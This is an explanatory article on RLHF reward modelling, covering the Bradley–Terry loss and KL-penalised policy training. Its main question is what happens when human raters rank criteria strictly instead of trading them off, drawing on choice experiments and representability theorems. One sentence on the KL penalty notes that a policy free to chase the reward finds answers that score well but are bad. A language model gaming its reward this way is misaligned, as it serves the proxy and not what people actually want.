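# Reward models trained on comparisons by raters who rank criteria instead of trading them off

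## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and raters who do not trade off

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which answers are better. Developers use it for tasks that have no answer key. Most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer even if they can't write down a rule for clarity. Developers use such judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

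The usual interpretation of that score assumes that people weigh every difference between the answers, and that a large enough gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. In choice experiments, at least, some people instead start with the criterion that matters most to them and consider the next only when the first does not decide between the options. A score fitted to their choices may then imply trade-offs they never made.

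### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score answers the language model writes, and adjust the language model towards higher scores.

The comparisons come from raters, who are people or models standing in for them. In the basic set-up, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. When the AI company Anthropic trained early versions of its model Claude, it had raters mark this on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that almost everyone reduces the judgments to "chosen" and "rejected"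 before training. These labels leave out the rater's reason for choosing, so a rater who weighed six criteria and a rater who looked at only one leave the same record if they pick the same answer.

The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the network's internal representation of the whole text into one number. Call the numbers for two answers r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links them to the rater's choice:

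P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

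Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually chose:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen answer's. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

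In the last step the language model goes by the name of policy: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every answer it might write. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the standard objective. The policy should maximise, on average over prompts and over the answers it writes,

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ the language model as it stood before this step. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy free to chase it will find answers that score well and are bad. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A small β therefore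 magnifies small differences in score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the difficulty with raters remains. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO removes the need for a reward model to generalise to new answers but still uses Bradley–Terry to convert pairwise preferences into a score for each answer.

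### What a weighted sum takes for granted

A criterion is one respect in which a rater judges the options, such as accuracy, safety or style. According to Lambert, a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, among other things, into a single number. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this ambition to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that everything in life could be weighed, and lists among the assumptions behind RLHF that any and all preferences can be quantified and measured. A single score requires the stronger assumption that measurements of different criteria, such as accuracy and style, can be put on one scale.

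The simplest such scale is a weighted sum. Suppose accuracy and style are the only criteria, and the reward is

r = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · style

with both weights positive. The difference between two answers is then w₁ times the accuracy gap plus w₂ times the style gap. If A leads on accuracy by d, then B draws level as soon as it leads on style by (w₁/w₂) · d. The ratio w₁/w₂ is the exchange rate: how many units of the lower criterion make up for one unit of the higher. Raising w₁ makes accuracy dearer. But no finite weight makes it priceless, and if the style scale runs far enough, some gain in style will pay for any loss of accuracy. A decision rule with this property is a trade-off rule (the literature also says "compensatory"), and a reward that is linear in the criteria commits its user to one.

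A real reward model is a neural network and need not be linear in the criteria. Its score might rise less for the ninth point of style than for the second, so the amount of style needed to offset a given loss of accuracy can vary. But as long as the score changes continuously with accuracy and rises with style, a gain in style can still offset a small enough loss of accuracy.

### Rules that do not trade

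Under a non-trading ("non-compensatory") rule, no gain on a lower-ranked criterion makes up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Several such rules recur in the literature, and they differ mostly in what counts as a tie and where the order of criteria comes from.

Under the simplest rule, strict priority, the rater decides by the most important criterion and uses the next only when the options tie exactly on the first. Economists call this rule lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

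A threshold priority rule treats differences below a set size as ties. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who regards intelligence as far more important than experience but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer takes the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, start from a definition that allows a longer list of criteria, in which the rater goes down the list and chooses by the first criterion on which the options differ by more than a fixed threshold. The rule is sensible when the top criterion is hard to measure, as accuracy surely is when a rater has a few minutes to check a long answer. It can also produce a preference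 cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no single score can reproduce.

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed take-the-best as a procedure for guessing facts. Someone who has to say which of two cities is larger goes through the available cues from most to least reliable and answers by the first one that tells the cities apart, without looking up or integrating the rest. A rater who cannot verify a medical claim and so picks the answer that cites a source is doing much the same thing. The order of the cues here reflects how well they predict the truth, not how much the rater cares about them.

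*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) describes a way to choose among any number of options. Each option is a set of aspects, which are features it either has or lacks. The chooser selects an aspect at random, with weightier aspects more likely to come up early, drops every option without it, and repeats this until one option remains. The same rater can therefore go by "contains no errors" on Monday and "is under 200 words" on Tuesday, and reach opposite verdicts without trading anything off on either day.

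Weighted sums and threshold rules look like different species, but Tversky fits both into one formula. Write u₁(A) for the subjective value of A on the first criterion, and so on down the list. A rater prefers A to B when

φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(A) − uₙ(B)) > 0

Each function φ converts a gap on one criterion into an advantage or disadvantage. If every φ is a straight line through zero, the formula reduces to the weighted sum. It gives the threshold rule if φ₁ is a step function that stays at zero while the gap is small, then jumps to a value that the other criteria combined cannot reach. Many curves lie between a straight line and a step, so real raters need not follow either rule exactly.

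The formula also shows the difference between two procedures that Tversky calls "horizontal" and "vertical" processing. The weighted sum is horizontal, since it adds up the merits of each option separately and then compares the totals. Vertical processing compares the options one criterion at a time and looks at the gaps. He thought this was easier for people because each comparison stays within one kind of unit. A standard reward model can only work horizontally because it scores each answer without reference to the other, while a rater who sees two answers side by side can work vertically.

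### One pair under three rules

In a made-up example, two answers explain how a vaccine works. On a ten-point scale, answer A scores 8.2 for accuracy and 4 for style, while answer B scores 8.0 for accuracy and 9 for style. If accuracy ranks above style, this is a conflict pair, meaning that one option is better on the higher-ranked criterion and the other is better on a lower-ranked one. These rules can give different results only on conflict pairs, because if A were better on both criteria, none of them would select B.

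Suppose accuracy is every rater's most important criterion. A rater with a strict priority rule chooses A because it scores 0.2 points higher on accuracy, regardless of the quality of the writing.

A rater who uses a threshold priority rule and ignores accuracy gaps of up to 0.5 treats the answers as tied on accuracy and chooses B for its better style.

Suppose the weighted sum uses weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for style, so three style points are worth one accuracy point. A scores 0.6 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.72 and B scores 0.6 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.60. B's score is 0.88 higher, so under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that a rater picks B is 71%. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 0.35. If the rater picks A, the loss is about 1.23, and training will push the two scores towards each other.

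So far the threshold rule and the weighted sum agree, and a developer who saw only this choice could not tell them apart. They separate when A gets more accurate. Raise its accuracy to 9.0 and leave everything else alone:

| Rule | A ahead by 0.2 on accuracy | A ahead by 1.0 on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | A | A |
| Threshold priority (0.5) | B | A |
| Weighted sum (0.6 and 0.2) | B | B |

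When A leads by 1.0 points in accuracy, the threshold rater switches to A. The weighted sum still favours B, now with a probability of 60%, and would do so until A's accuracy lead reached about 1.67 points. That switching point is proportional to B's lead in style, so if B's style lead were halved, A would need only half the accuracy lead. The threshold rater's switching point stays at 0.5 whatever the style gap.

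The last step of training enlarges a disagreement over one pair. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write either answer in the original pair before it is trained on the weighted-sum reward. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes B about 2.4 times as often as A, which matches the reward model's odds that raters prefer B. With β = 0.1, the ratio is more than 6,000 to one. If the raters in fact followed a strict priority rule, they would all prefer A, and this policy would almost never write it.

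Here, "ordering" means the order in which a rater ranks the criteria. Research on raters also uses the word for the effect of which answer comes first or appears on the left. Experimenters can cancel out that effect by randomising positions, as Tversky did with the left and right positions of the gambles he showed to students. Randomising positions does not change how a rater ranks the criteria, so a rater who puts accuracy before style does so wherever the answers appear on the screen.

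Fitting a reward model to such raters raises three questions. First, which of these rules can a single score per answer represent, and how closely can it approximate the others? Second, fitting with the Bradley–Terry loss produces a score whatever rule the raters used, so what determines the exchange rate implied by that score if the raters had none? Third, how much of the damage can developers repair by asking raters different questions, fitting a different model to their answers, or combining the criteria differently when training the policy?

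## Evidence that people decide by one criterion at a time

The more people judge this way, the more these questions matter. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people choose without trading one criterion off against another, mostly in choices about gambles, applicants, medical care and travel. Their results conflict, and their participants were not comparing a language model's answers. But picking the better of two described options is similar enough to a rater's task for the results to be relevant.

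### Preference cycles in choices between gambles

A threshold priority rule can produce a preference cycle when several differences, each too small to count, add up to one large enough to count. Tversky built five gambles to create this situation. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Average winnings rose steadily from $1.46 for the first gamble to $1.83 for the last. Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge.

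Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, but to take the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last. In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard undergraduates did this. Those eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair 20 times. One student picked the first gamble over the second in 75% of trials, the second over the third in 85%, the third over the fourth in 80% and the fourth over the fifth in 85%. If each gamble had a single score that fit those choices, the first would score well above the fifth, but the student picked the first over the fifth in only 15% of trials. Six of the eight students had cycles like this, and the result was statistically significant for five of them.

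These eight had already shown the pattern at the screening, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common cycles are. Tversky wanted only to learn whether he could produce them reliably, and under what conditions. Of 36 other students who came for a single session, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning. This would happen if people ignored differences below some threshold, since larger steps are more likely to exceed it.

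In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two college applicants to admit, given percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen passed a similar screening. Tversky estimated how large a gap in intellectual ability each of them needed before choosing by that score, then created new applicants whose neighbouring scores differed by less than that gap. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of the triples of applicants. Random inconsistency around a stable ranking would have given 19.9%, and the threshold rule predicted 30.2%. None of the students had noticed the cycles in their choices.

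Later researchers disputed these findings. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) traced the controversy to Tversky's statistics, which did not allow for participants having different true orders of preference. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered his data along with others' and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of preference cycles.

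A student whose ranking changed from week to week, but was consistent at any one time, could also produce similar percentages. Whenever such a student prefers the fifth gamble to the first, at least one preference between neighbouring gambles must also be reversed. For the student described above, the rates of reversal between neighbours add up to 75%, so changes of mind alone could reduce the first gamble's share against the fifth to as little as 25%, or 5 trials in 20. The student chose the first gamble in 3 trials, only slightly fewer.

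The rule did not do well in newer experiments either. Birnbaum (2010) ran three more tests with gambles and found few people whose choices fit any threshold priority rule.

Even an undisputed cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, would not show that someone refused to trade one criterion off against another. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, his general formula, which adds up the differences between two options on each criterion, rules out cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. Someone who gives large differences more than proportional weight will therefore have cyclic preferences among some options, while still letting a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another.

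### Choosing between options of equal value

Slovic (1974), in *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, used a simpler approach, in which people first said what would make two options equally good and later chose between them. In one pair, the options were gift packages. A participant might see one package with $20 in cash and an $18 coupon book, and another with $10 in cash and a coupon book of unstated value. The participant then filled in the value that would make the packages equally attractive, a task called matching. Somebody who writes $32 has judged that an extra $14 in coupons makes up for $10 less in cash.

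In the largest experiment, 101 people matched ten such pairs, worked on something else, and then chose between the options they had made equal. They chose the option that was better on the criterion they considered more important 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. The figure ranged from 64% for athletes, described by chin-ups and sit-ups, to 88% for the gift packages. When the participants chose again a week later, 80% of their answers were the same.

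Slovic saw that faulty matching could explain this. Participants might have given the main criterion too little weight when they filled in the blank, so the options were never equal. He therefore dropped the matching task in his last experiment and told 11 colleagues, all typists or people who depended on typists, to assume that one typist's better quality exactly offset another's greater speed. Ten of them picked the typist with the better quality.

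The participants in the matching experiments traded one criterion against the other when they filled in the blank, so they were not following a strict priority rule throughout. For someone who puts cash strictly first, no coupon book makes up for $10 less in cash, so the blank has no correct answer. Their choices show that they used a priority order when the options were equally good overall. Slovic's explanation was that people like choices they can easily justify to themselves and others, and "it was better on what matters most" is an easy justification.

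Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found that people give the most important criterion more weight when they choose than when they match. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. It affects any method that collects choices, including almost all reward modelling, where raters pick the better of two answers. In a matching task, the same rater would say how much clearer the second answer has to be to make up for its factual slip, and that judgment may well conflict with the rater's choices.

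Slovic's participants had matched the options to be equal in value. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices that go one way 78% of the time, Slovic's average, would put the gap in value at about 1.27 points, which is a rough measure of how far the choices conflict with the matches. Collecting more choices would make that estimate more precise, but a developer still wouldn't know whether the choices or the matches come closer to what the rater wants.

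### Surveys of parents and travellers

Economists face the same problem when they ask the public about services. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between two hypothetical options that differ on several criteria, and the researcher infers from their choices how much of one criterion they would give up for another. Scott (2002), in *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, checked whether respondents made such trade-offs at all, using choices by 3,891 parents and guardians of young children about night and weekend care from general practitioners (GPs).

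Many people in Scott's study had what he calls a dominant preference, meaning that their choices followed a single criterion. On a first count, 58% decided by whether the doctor seemed to listen, 10% by waiting time and 7% by whether they could see a GP from their own practice. But some of these people did not rank that criterion first when asked, so it is doubtful that they were following it. Scott's overall figure for dominant preferences is 45%, which is still a large share, but it may include people who would have accepted less on their main criterion in return for a bigger improvement on the others than any question offered.

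In *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys*, van de Kaa (2017) found evidence in the other direction by reanalysing 7,147 questionnaires from Dutch travel surveys of 1988 and 1997. Each respondent made 12 choices between two versions of a trip that differed only in time and cost. The answers of over 80% of respondents fell into fewer than 1% of the 4,096 possible sequences, so most people were probably applying some rule consistently.

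A given sequence often fits several rules. To separate them, van de Kaa predicted which travellers would produce which sequence under each rule, based on circumstances such as income and free time, and compared these predictions with the sequences that different groups produced. Trade-off rules explained most of the answers once he allowed for loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Each of the strict and threshold priority rules he tried added little, if anything, to this explanation.

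His table of answers also limits how many respondents can have followed a strict priority rule. In the version for short trips, only 13% paid 3 guilders to avoid a five-minute delay, so at most 13% can have put time first in all 12 choices. Only 7% accepted a trip that took 20 minutes longer to save half a guilder, so at most 7% can have put cost first every time. The amounts were larger in the versions for longer trips. Unless some answered by mistake, no more than a fifth of the short-trip respondents can have followed a strict priority rule.

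It is unclear why the parents and the travellers differ so much. Travellers had only two criteria, both stated in exact numbers, and most people have some practice at paying to save time. People have no familiar price for a doctor who listens, or for accuracy or tone in a model's answers. That would make judging those answers more like the GP survey, but this analogy is weak evidence. Van de Kaa recommends repeating his analysis on surveys with more complicated choices.

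### Rules that people describe in their own words

Surveys record people's choices, so researchers have to infer the rule behind them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) instead used interviews to ask 20 members of the American public to explain their decisions. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that decides who should get a donated kidney. They compared three pairs of patients described by six criteria: years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Two of the pairs came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their minds about them.

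Seven participants ignored small differences on criteria they otherwise cared about. One of them dismissed a two-year gap on the waiting list and decided by a five-year gap in life expectancy. Some set thresholds on the values themselves, so that a patient with one dependent tied with a patient with two.

Four participants decided by the most important criterion on which the patients differed enough. One of them stated a threshold priority rule almost exactly, putting years of life first and counting dependents "only if the first factor is close". In difficult cases, eight participants relied on one prominent criterion, often after discarding others, and four gave the patients points and compared the totals.

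These groups overlap. The participant who clearly stated the threshold rule is also among the four who used points. Another participant counted points in one comparison and used the most important criterion when the next comparison was a tie. When the interviewers described five decision strategies and asked which fitted best, many participants chose the one that assigns weights to criteria and adds them up, but could not say what the weights were.

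These interviews with twenty people about hard hypothetical cases cannot show how common any of the rules is, and people do not always know how they decide. The interviews do resemble a rater's work in that participants compared pairs of options on several criteria. They also suggest that dividing raters into those who trade criteria off and those who don't may be too crude, because the same person can do both within half an hour.

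### Raters of language-model answers

With paid raters, the order of criteria may come from the instructions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, built a test for reward models from 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Five master's students in law checked which answer in each pair was better. Most of the answers consist of some reasoning followed by a final output, and the written guideline gives these parts an order:

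1. Judge mainly by how well the final output meets a rubric, which lists what a good answer to that question must contain.
2. If the answers are similar on the rubric, a clear quality problem in one of them, such as a serious professional error, may decide.
3. Compare the reasoning only when the final outputs are close in quality.

This guideline is very nearly a threshold priority rule, and a student can apply it without believing that reasoning matters less. It is not absolute, because a separate instruction requires students to penalise any answer that omits the reasoning. The guideline also doesn't define "close", so two students could follow it faithfully and still disagree.

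The finished data provide little evidence of how often the lower steps were used. Huang and colleagues selected pairs with a clear gap in automatic scores, then kept only those on which the student agreed with the automatic verdict. Both filters probably removed many of the close cases in which the reasoning would have determined the choice.

Finding out which order raters adopt without such instructions is harder. One approach is to test which features of the answers, such as accuracy, length and tone, best predict raters' choices. But a large average weight on accuracy does not show that raters refuse to trade it for other features.

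Suppose that when one answer is more accurate and the other has better style, the more accurate answer wins 80% of the time. All the raters may be trading accuracy against style at the same rate, with the style lead too small to compensate in four pairs out of five. Or four in five raters may always choose by accuracy and the fifth always by style. The average weight could be the same in both cases. A study could tell them apart only by enlarging the style leads while leaving accuracy unchanged. The more accurate answer would then win less often in the first case and just as often as before in the second.

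Neither Huang and colleagues nor the choice experiments ran this test on people judging model answers. The results from gambles, patients and trips make it plausible that some of these raters do not trade criteria off against each other, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage of raters this is.

### A held priority, a shortcut or an instruction

Raters may rank criteria instead of trading them off because they believe one criterion matters more than any amount of another, because a shortcut saves effort, or because the instructions require it. These reasons can lead to identical choices, but changing the task should affect those choices differently. A rater who believes that no amount of polish excuses a false medical claim should still reject a polished answer that contains one after an hour's thought. A rater who checks only the first paragraph because the answers are long may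 decide differently with shorter answers or more time.

The kidney interviews include both kinds. The participant who treated one dependent and two as equal had a moral reason, which was that the suffering of a child who might lose a parent is enormous in either case. Another participant, stuck on a difficult pair, decided by years of life "in a spot of indecisiveness", which seems to have been a way to settle the choice more than a conviction.

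People can also relax a stated priority when questioned. In a follow-up to the typist experiment, Slovic asked one typist whether quality was so important that speed could not offset it, and the typist said yes. Slovic then described a modest difference in quality and a considerable one in speed. The typist agreed that speed could make up for the difference in quality, but still leaned towards quality.

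*Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment* (Slovic and MacPhillamy, 1974) provides the best evidence for a shortcut. Participants predicted which of two students would get better college grades. Both students had a score on one shared criterion, such as English, and each had a score on another criterion that the other student lacked. Participants gave the shared criterion more weight, even when warned not to overweight it, probably because comparing two English scores takes less effort than comparing a score for quantitative aptitude with one for the need to achieve. If the same thing happens with model answers, raters will rely too much on features visible in both answers, such as length, and too little on a claim that appears in only one.

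Scott found that both the complexity of the choices and people's past experiences influenced dominant preferences, so his results may reflect a mixture of shortcuts and settled views. Complexity would be expected to matter if people were using a shortcut, while experience of out-of-hours care could give a parent a settled view about what matters most.

Instructions had an influence even in Tversky's work. He told the students who judged college applicants that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The first remark gave the students a criterion to put first, and the second gave them a reason to ignore small gaps in scores. At least some of the cycles in that experiment may therefore be due as much to the instructions as to the students' own way of judging.

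Why raters rank criteria affects what a developer should do with the labels. If the ranking reflects priorities the raters hold, it is part of what they want, and the reward should preserve it. If the ranking is a shortcut, the developer has reason to make the task easier, because a reward model that reproduces the shortcut will train the language model to satisfy hurried readers. If the ranking came from a guideline, the developer already knows the order but still has to find out how small a difference had to be for each rater to count it as close.

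## Which priority rules a single reward score can represent

To preserve a rater's priorities, a reward score must be higher for one answer than for another exactly when the rater prefers the first. Economists say such a score represents the rater's preferences. Whether one exists depends on the rater's rule and on how many levels of each criterion the rater can tell apart.

### Criteria with a few levels

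Suppose a rater compares two answers by checking whether each is safe, then whether it is correct, then whether it is short, and prefers the one that passes the first check on which they differ. A score that gives 4 points for safe, 2 for correct and 1 for short reproduces these choices exactly. An answer that is safe but wrong and long gets 4 points, while one that is unsafe but correct and short gets 3. The eight combinations get the scores 0 to 7, in the rater's order.

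The weights 4, 2 and 1 preserve the priority order because each is larger than the sum of those below it. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, calls such weights noncompensatory and gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as an example. The weights 4, 2 and 1 still imply an exchange rate, since two units of correctness would make up for one of safety, but a yes-or-no criterion can contribute only one unit.

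Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, extend the result to any finite number of levels. A weighted sum represents strict priority if and only if, for every criterion k,

w_k × (smallest step on k) > sum of w_j × (full range of j), over all criteria j below k

If the condition fails, the score doesn't rank one answer above another when it is better by the smallest step on criterion k but worse by the full range on every criterion below it. The rater still chooses that answer. Hours, minutes and seconds satisfy the condition with weights of 3,600, 60 and 1, because one hour is longer than 59 minutes and 59 seconds.

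For the two answers about vaccines, the condition requires a much higher ratio of accuracy weight to style weight than 0.6 to 0.2. If both scales run from 0 to 10 and accuracy moves in steps of 0.1, accuracy needs more than 100 times the weight of style. With weights of 101 and 1, answer A scores 832.2 and answer B scores 817.0, so the more accurate answer ranks higher, as strict priority requires.

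Any steeper weights would produce the same ranking. For example, the weights 100, 10 and 1 rank the eight yes-or-no combinations in the same order as 4, 2 and 1, so the rater's ranking cannot determine the ratios between the weights. Kohli and Jedidi therefore warn against interpreting the weights as how much the person choosing values each criterion.

Weighted sums can also represent two looser rules that Kohli and Jedidi describe. In one, the chooser treats some levels of a criterion as equally good, as a rater might with accuracy scores of 9 and 10. In the other, the chooser ranks individual levels instead of whole criteria. One participant in their study of personal computers put Dell above all other brands, then went by price, and only then preferred Compaq to an unknown brand. A rater could similarly put "no dangerous errors" first, style second and "no errors at all" third. Two-thirds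 of the participants followed some kind of priority rule, but only one in five followed the standard one.

Weights that fail the condition can still give the strict-priority answer on most pairs. Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and sport, then checked how often the full sum picked the same option as the highest-weighted criterion on which the two options differed. When every criterion was reduced to two levels, only 17% of the fitted models on average had noncompensatory weights. In the median dataset, the two methods still agreed on 96% of pairs with two-level criteria, and on 85% with the original numerical criteria. These datasets describe objects, not raters' judgments, but they show why high agreement is weak evidence that a reward has preserved a priority: the two methods may differ only on a small number of pairs where the criteria conflict.

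### Criteria on a continuous scale

If accuracy can take any value on a continuous scale, it has no smallest step, and no finite weight is large enough. A more complicated function would not help either. Economists usually credit this result to Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof by contradiction, which works as follows for accuracy and style:

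1. Assume that a score r represents strict priority. Let accuracy be any number between 0 and 10, and consider only answers with a style of 1 or 2.
2. At any accuracy level a, the rater prefers the answer with better style, so r(a, 2) is greater than r(a, 1). These two scores are the ends of an interval on the number line.
3. If level b is more accurate than a, even by a hair, the rater prefers b whatever the style. So r(b, 1) is greater than r(a, 2), and the whole interval for b lies above the interval for a. No two intervals overlap.
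4. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, because there are fractions between any two points on the line. Pick one from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, every accuracy level now has a fraction of its own.
5. This is impossible, because there are more accuracy levels than fractions.

The last step relies on the fact that all fractions can be put in one list, but all the numbers between 0 and 10 cannot. If we order the positive fractions by the sum of numerator and denominator and put the negative ones in between, every fraction eventually appears. Mathematicians call a set that can be listed this way countable. For any list of numbers between 0 and 10, we can build a decimal using only 4s and 5s that differs from the first number in its first decimal place, from the second number in its second place, and so on, so the list doesn't contain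 it. If every accuracy level had its own fraction, the list of fractions would also give a list of accuracy levels, which is impossible.

The proof doesn't assume that r is linear, or even continuous, so it applies to a neural network of any size.

Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, found that a single score can represent strict priority if and only if every criterion except the least important has countably many levels. When accuracy outranks style, the score needs enough room between accuracy levels to fit all the differences in style. Whole-number accuracy leaves enough room, even if style is continuous and has no upper limit. One score that works is accuracy + σ(style), because the logistic function σ always lies between 0 and 1. An answer with an accuracy of 8 therefore always scores higher than one with an accuracy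 of 7, regardless of style.

Debreu also found a test for whether a score can represent a complete ranking without cycles, described in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024). A score exists if and only if there is a countable set of options such that, whenever the rater prefers one option to another, some member of the set ranks between them or ties with one of them. Strict priority on two continuous criteria fails this test because each of the uncountably many levels of the first criterion, accuracy, would need its own member.

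The impossibility proof does not apply to language-model answers, at least formally. An answer is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so the set of possible answers is countable. Dean proves that a score can represent any complete ranking of a countable set if the ranking contains no cycles. The proof assigns numbers to the options one at a time, choosing each number to match the option's rank among those already numbered.

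In practice, the problem is numerical precision. Three criteria that each run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 allow about a billion combinations, so a score with one point between neighbouring combinations would span about a billion points. The 32-bit floating-point numbers common in machine learning carry only about seven significant digits, too few to separate neighbours at the top of that span. Some proposed reward models avoid this by keeping a separate score for each criterion and comparing the scores in order of priority.

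### Thresholds and cycles

A rater who ignores small differences in accuracy doesn't need an infinitely fine score, but the threshold creates a worse problem. Because it applies to the difference between two answers, the rater's preferences can form a cycle, which no single score can represent. Suppose a rater ignores accuracy differences of up to 1 and then decides by style. The options, written as (accuracy, style), are X (0, 3), Y (0.8, 2) and Z (1.6, 1). The rater prefers X to Y and Y to Z on style, but prefers Z to X on accuracy.

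| Pair | Accuracy gap | Deciding criterion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.8 | Style | X |
| Y and Z | 0.8 | Style | Y |
| X and Z | 1.6 | Accuracy | Z |

A score for these choices would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible even with only three options.

Training with the Bradley–Terry loss still produces scores. Let a = r(X) − r(Y), b = r(Y) − r(Z) and c = r(Z) − r(X), which are the three leads that the rater's choices call for. If the data contain each pair equally often, the average loss is

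[−log σ(a) − log σ(b) − log σ(c)] / 3

The three leads add up to zero because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Since −log σ is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at the average lead of zero, which is log 2, or about 0.69. The best fit reaches this minimum by giving all three options the same score, a = b = c = 0. The loss would be the same if the rater had tossed a coin each time. Only repeated judgments of the same pair would show that this rater is perfectly consistent.

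If the rater instead sorts accuracy into fixed bands, the cycle disappears. Shi and colleagues give an example in which only the whole-number part of each higher-priority criterion counts, and a single score can represent the resulting ranking. Rounding down puts X and Y in band 0 and Z in band 1, so the rater ranks Z first, then X, then Y. Ten points per band plus the style score gives Z 11, X 3 and Y 2. The drawback is an arbitrary jump at each boundary, since the rater treats accuracies of 0.99 and 1.01 as different but 1.01 and 1.99 as equal.

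The wording of a guideline can therefore determine whether a single score can represent the raters' preferences. Raters are using bands if they first grade each answer as having no errors, minor errors or serious errors, and then compare the grades. The Chinese legal benchmark instead tests whether two outputs are "close", which is a threshold on their difference and can produce cycles.

Regenwetter and colleagues have questioned the evidence for cyclic preferences, so it is uncertain how often raters really have them. A dataset with only two answers per prompt cannot contain a complete cycle for any prompt, so a developer with such data might never see one. The rater would still be applying the same rule across prompts, accepting a loss of 0.8 points of accuracy for better style in one pair and refusing a loss of 1.6 in another, however large the gain in style.

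### Probabilities as well as order

A reward model has to match how often raters choose each answer, which is a stricter requirement than matching their order. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. For each prompt, every answer must have a positive number h such that, for all pairs in the data,

P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) = h(A) / h(B)

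If the Bradley–Terry model holds with score r, setting h = e^r satisfies the equation. Conversely, if the equation holds, r = log h is a Bradley–Terry score. The odds of A against C must therefore equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C.

A rater who errs at the same rate on every pair breaks this condition. Suppose the rater ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong answer 10% of the time through inattention. The odds are 9 to 1 for A against B and for B against C, so Bradley–Terry requires odds of 81 to 1 for A against C, or a probability of 98.8%. The actual probability is 90%. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit ranks the answers correctly but predicts about 84% for each neighbouring pair and 96% for A against C, instead of 90% for all three.

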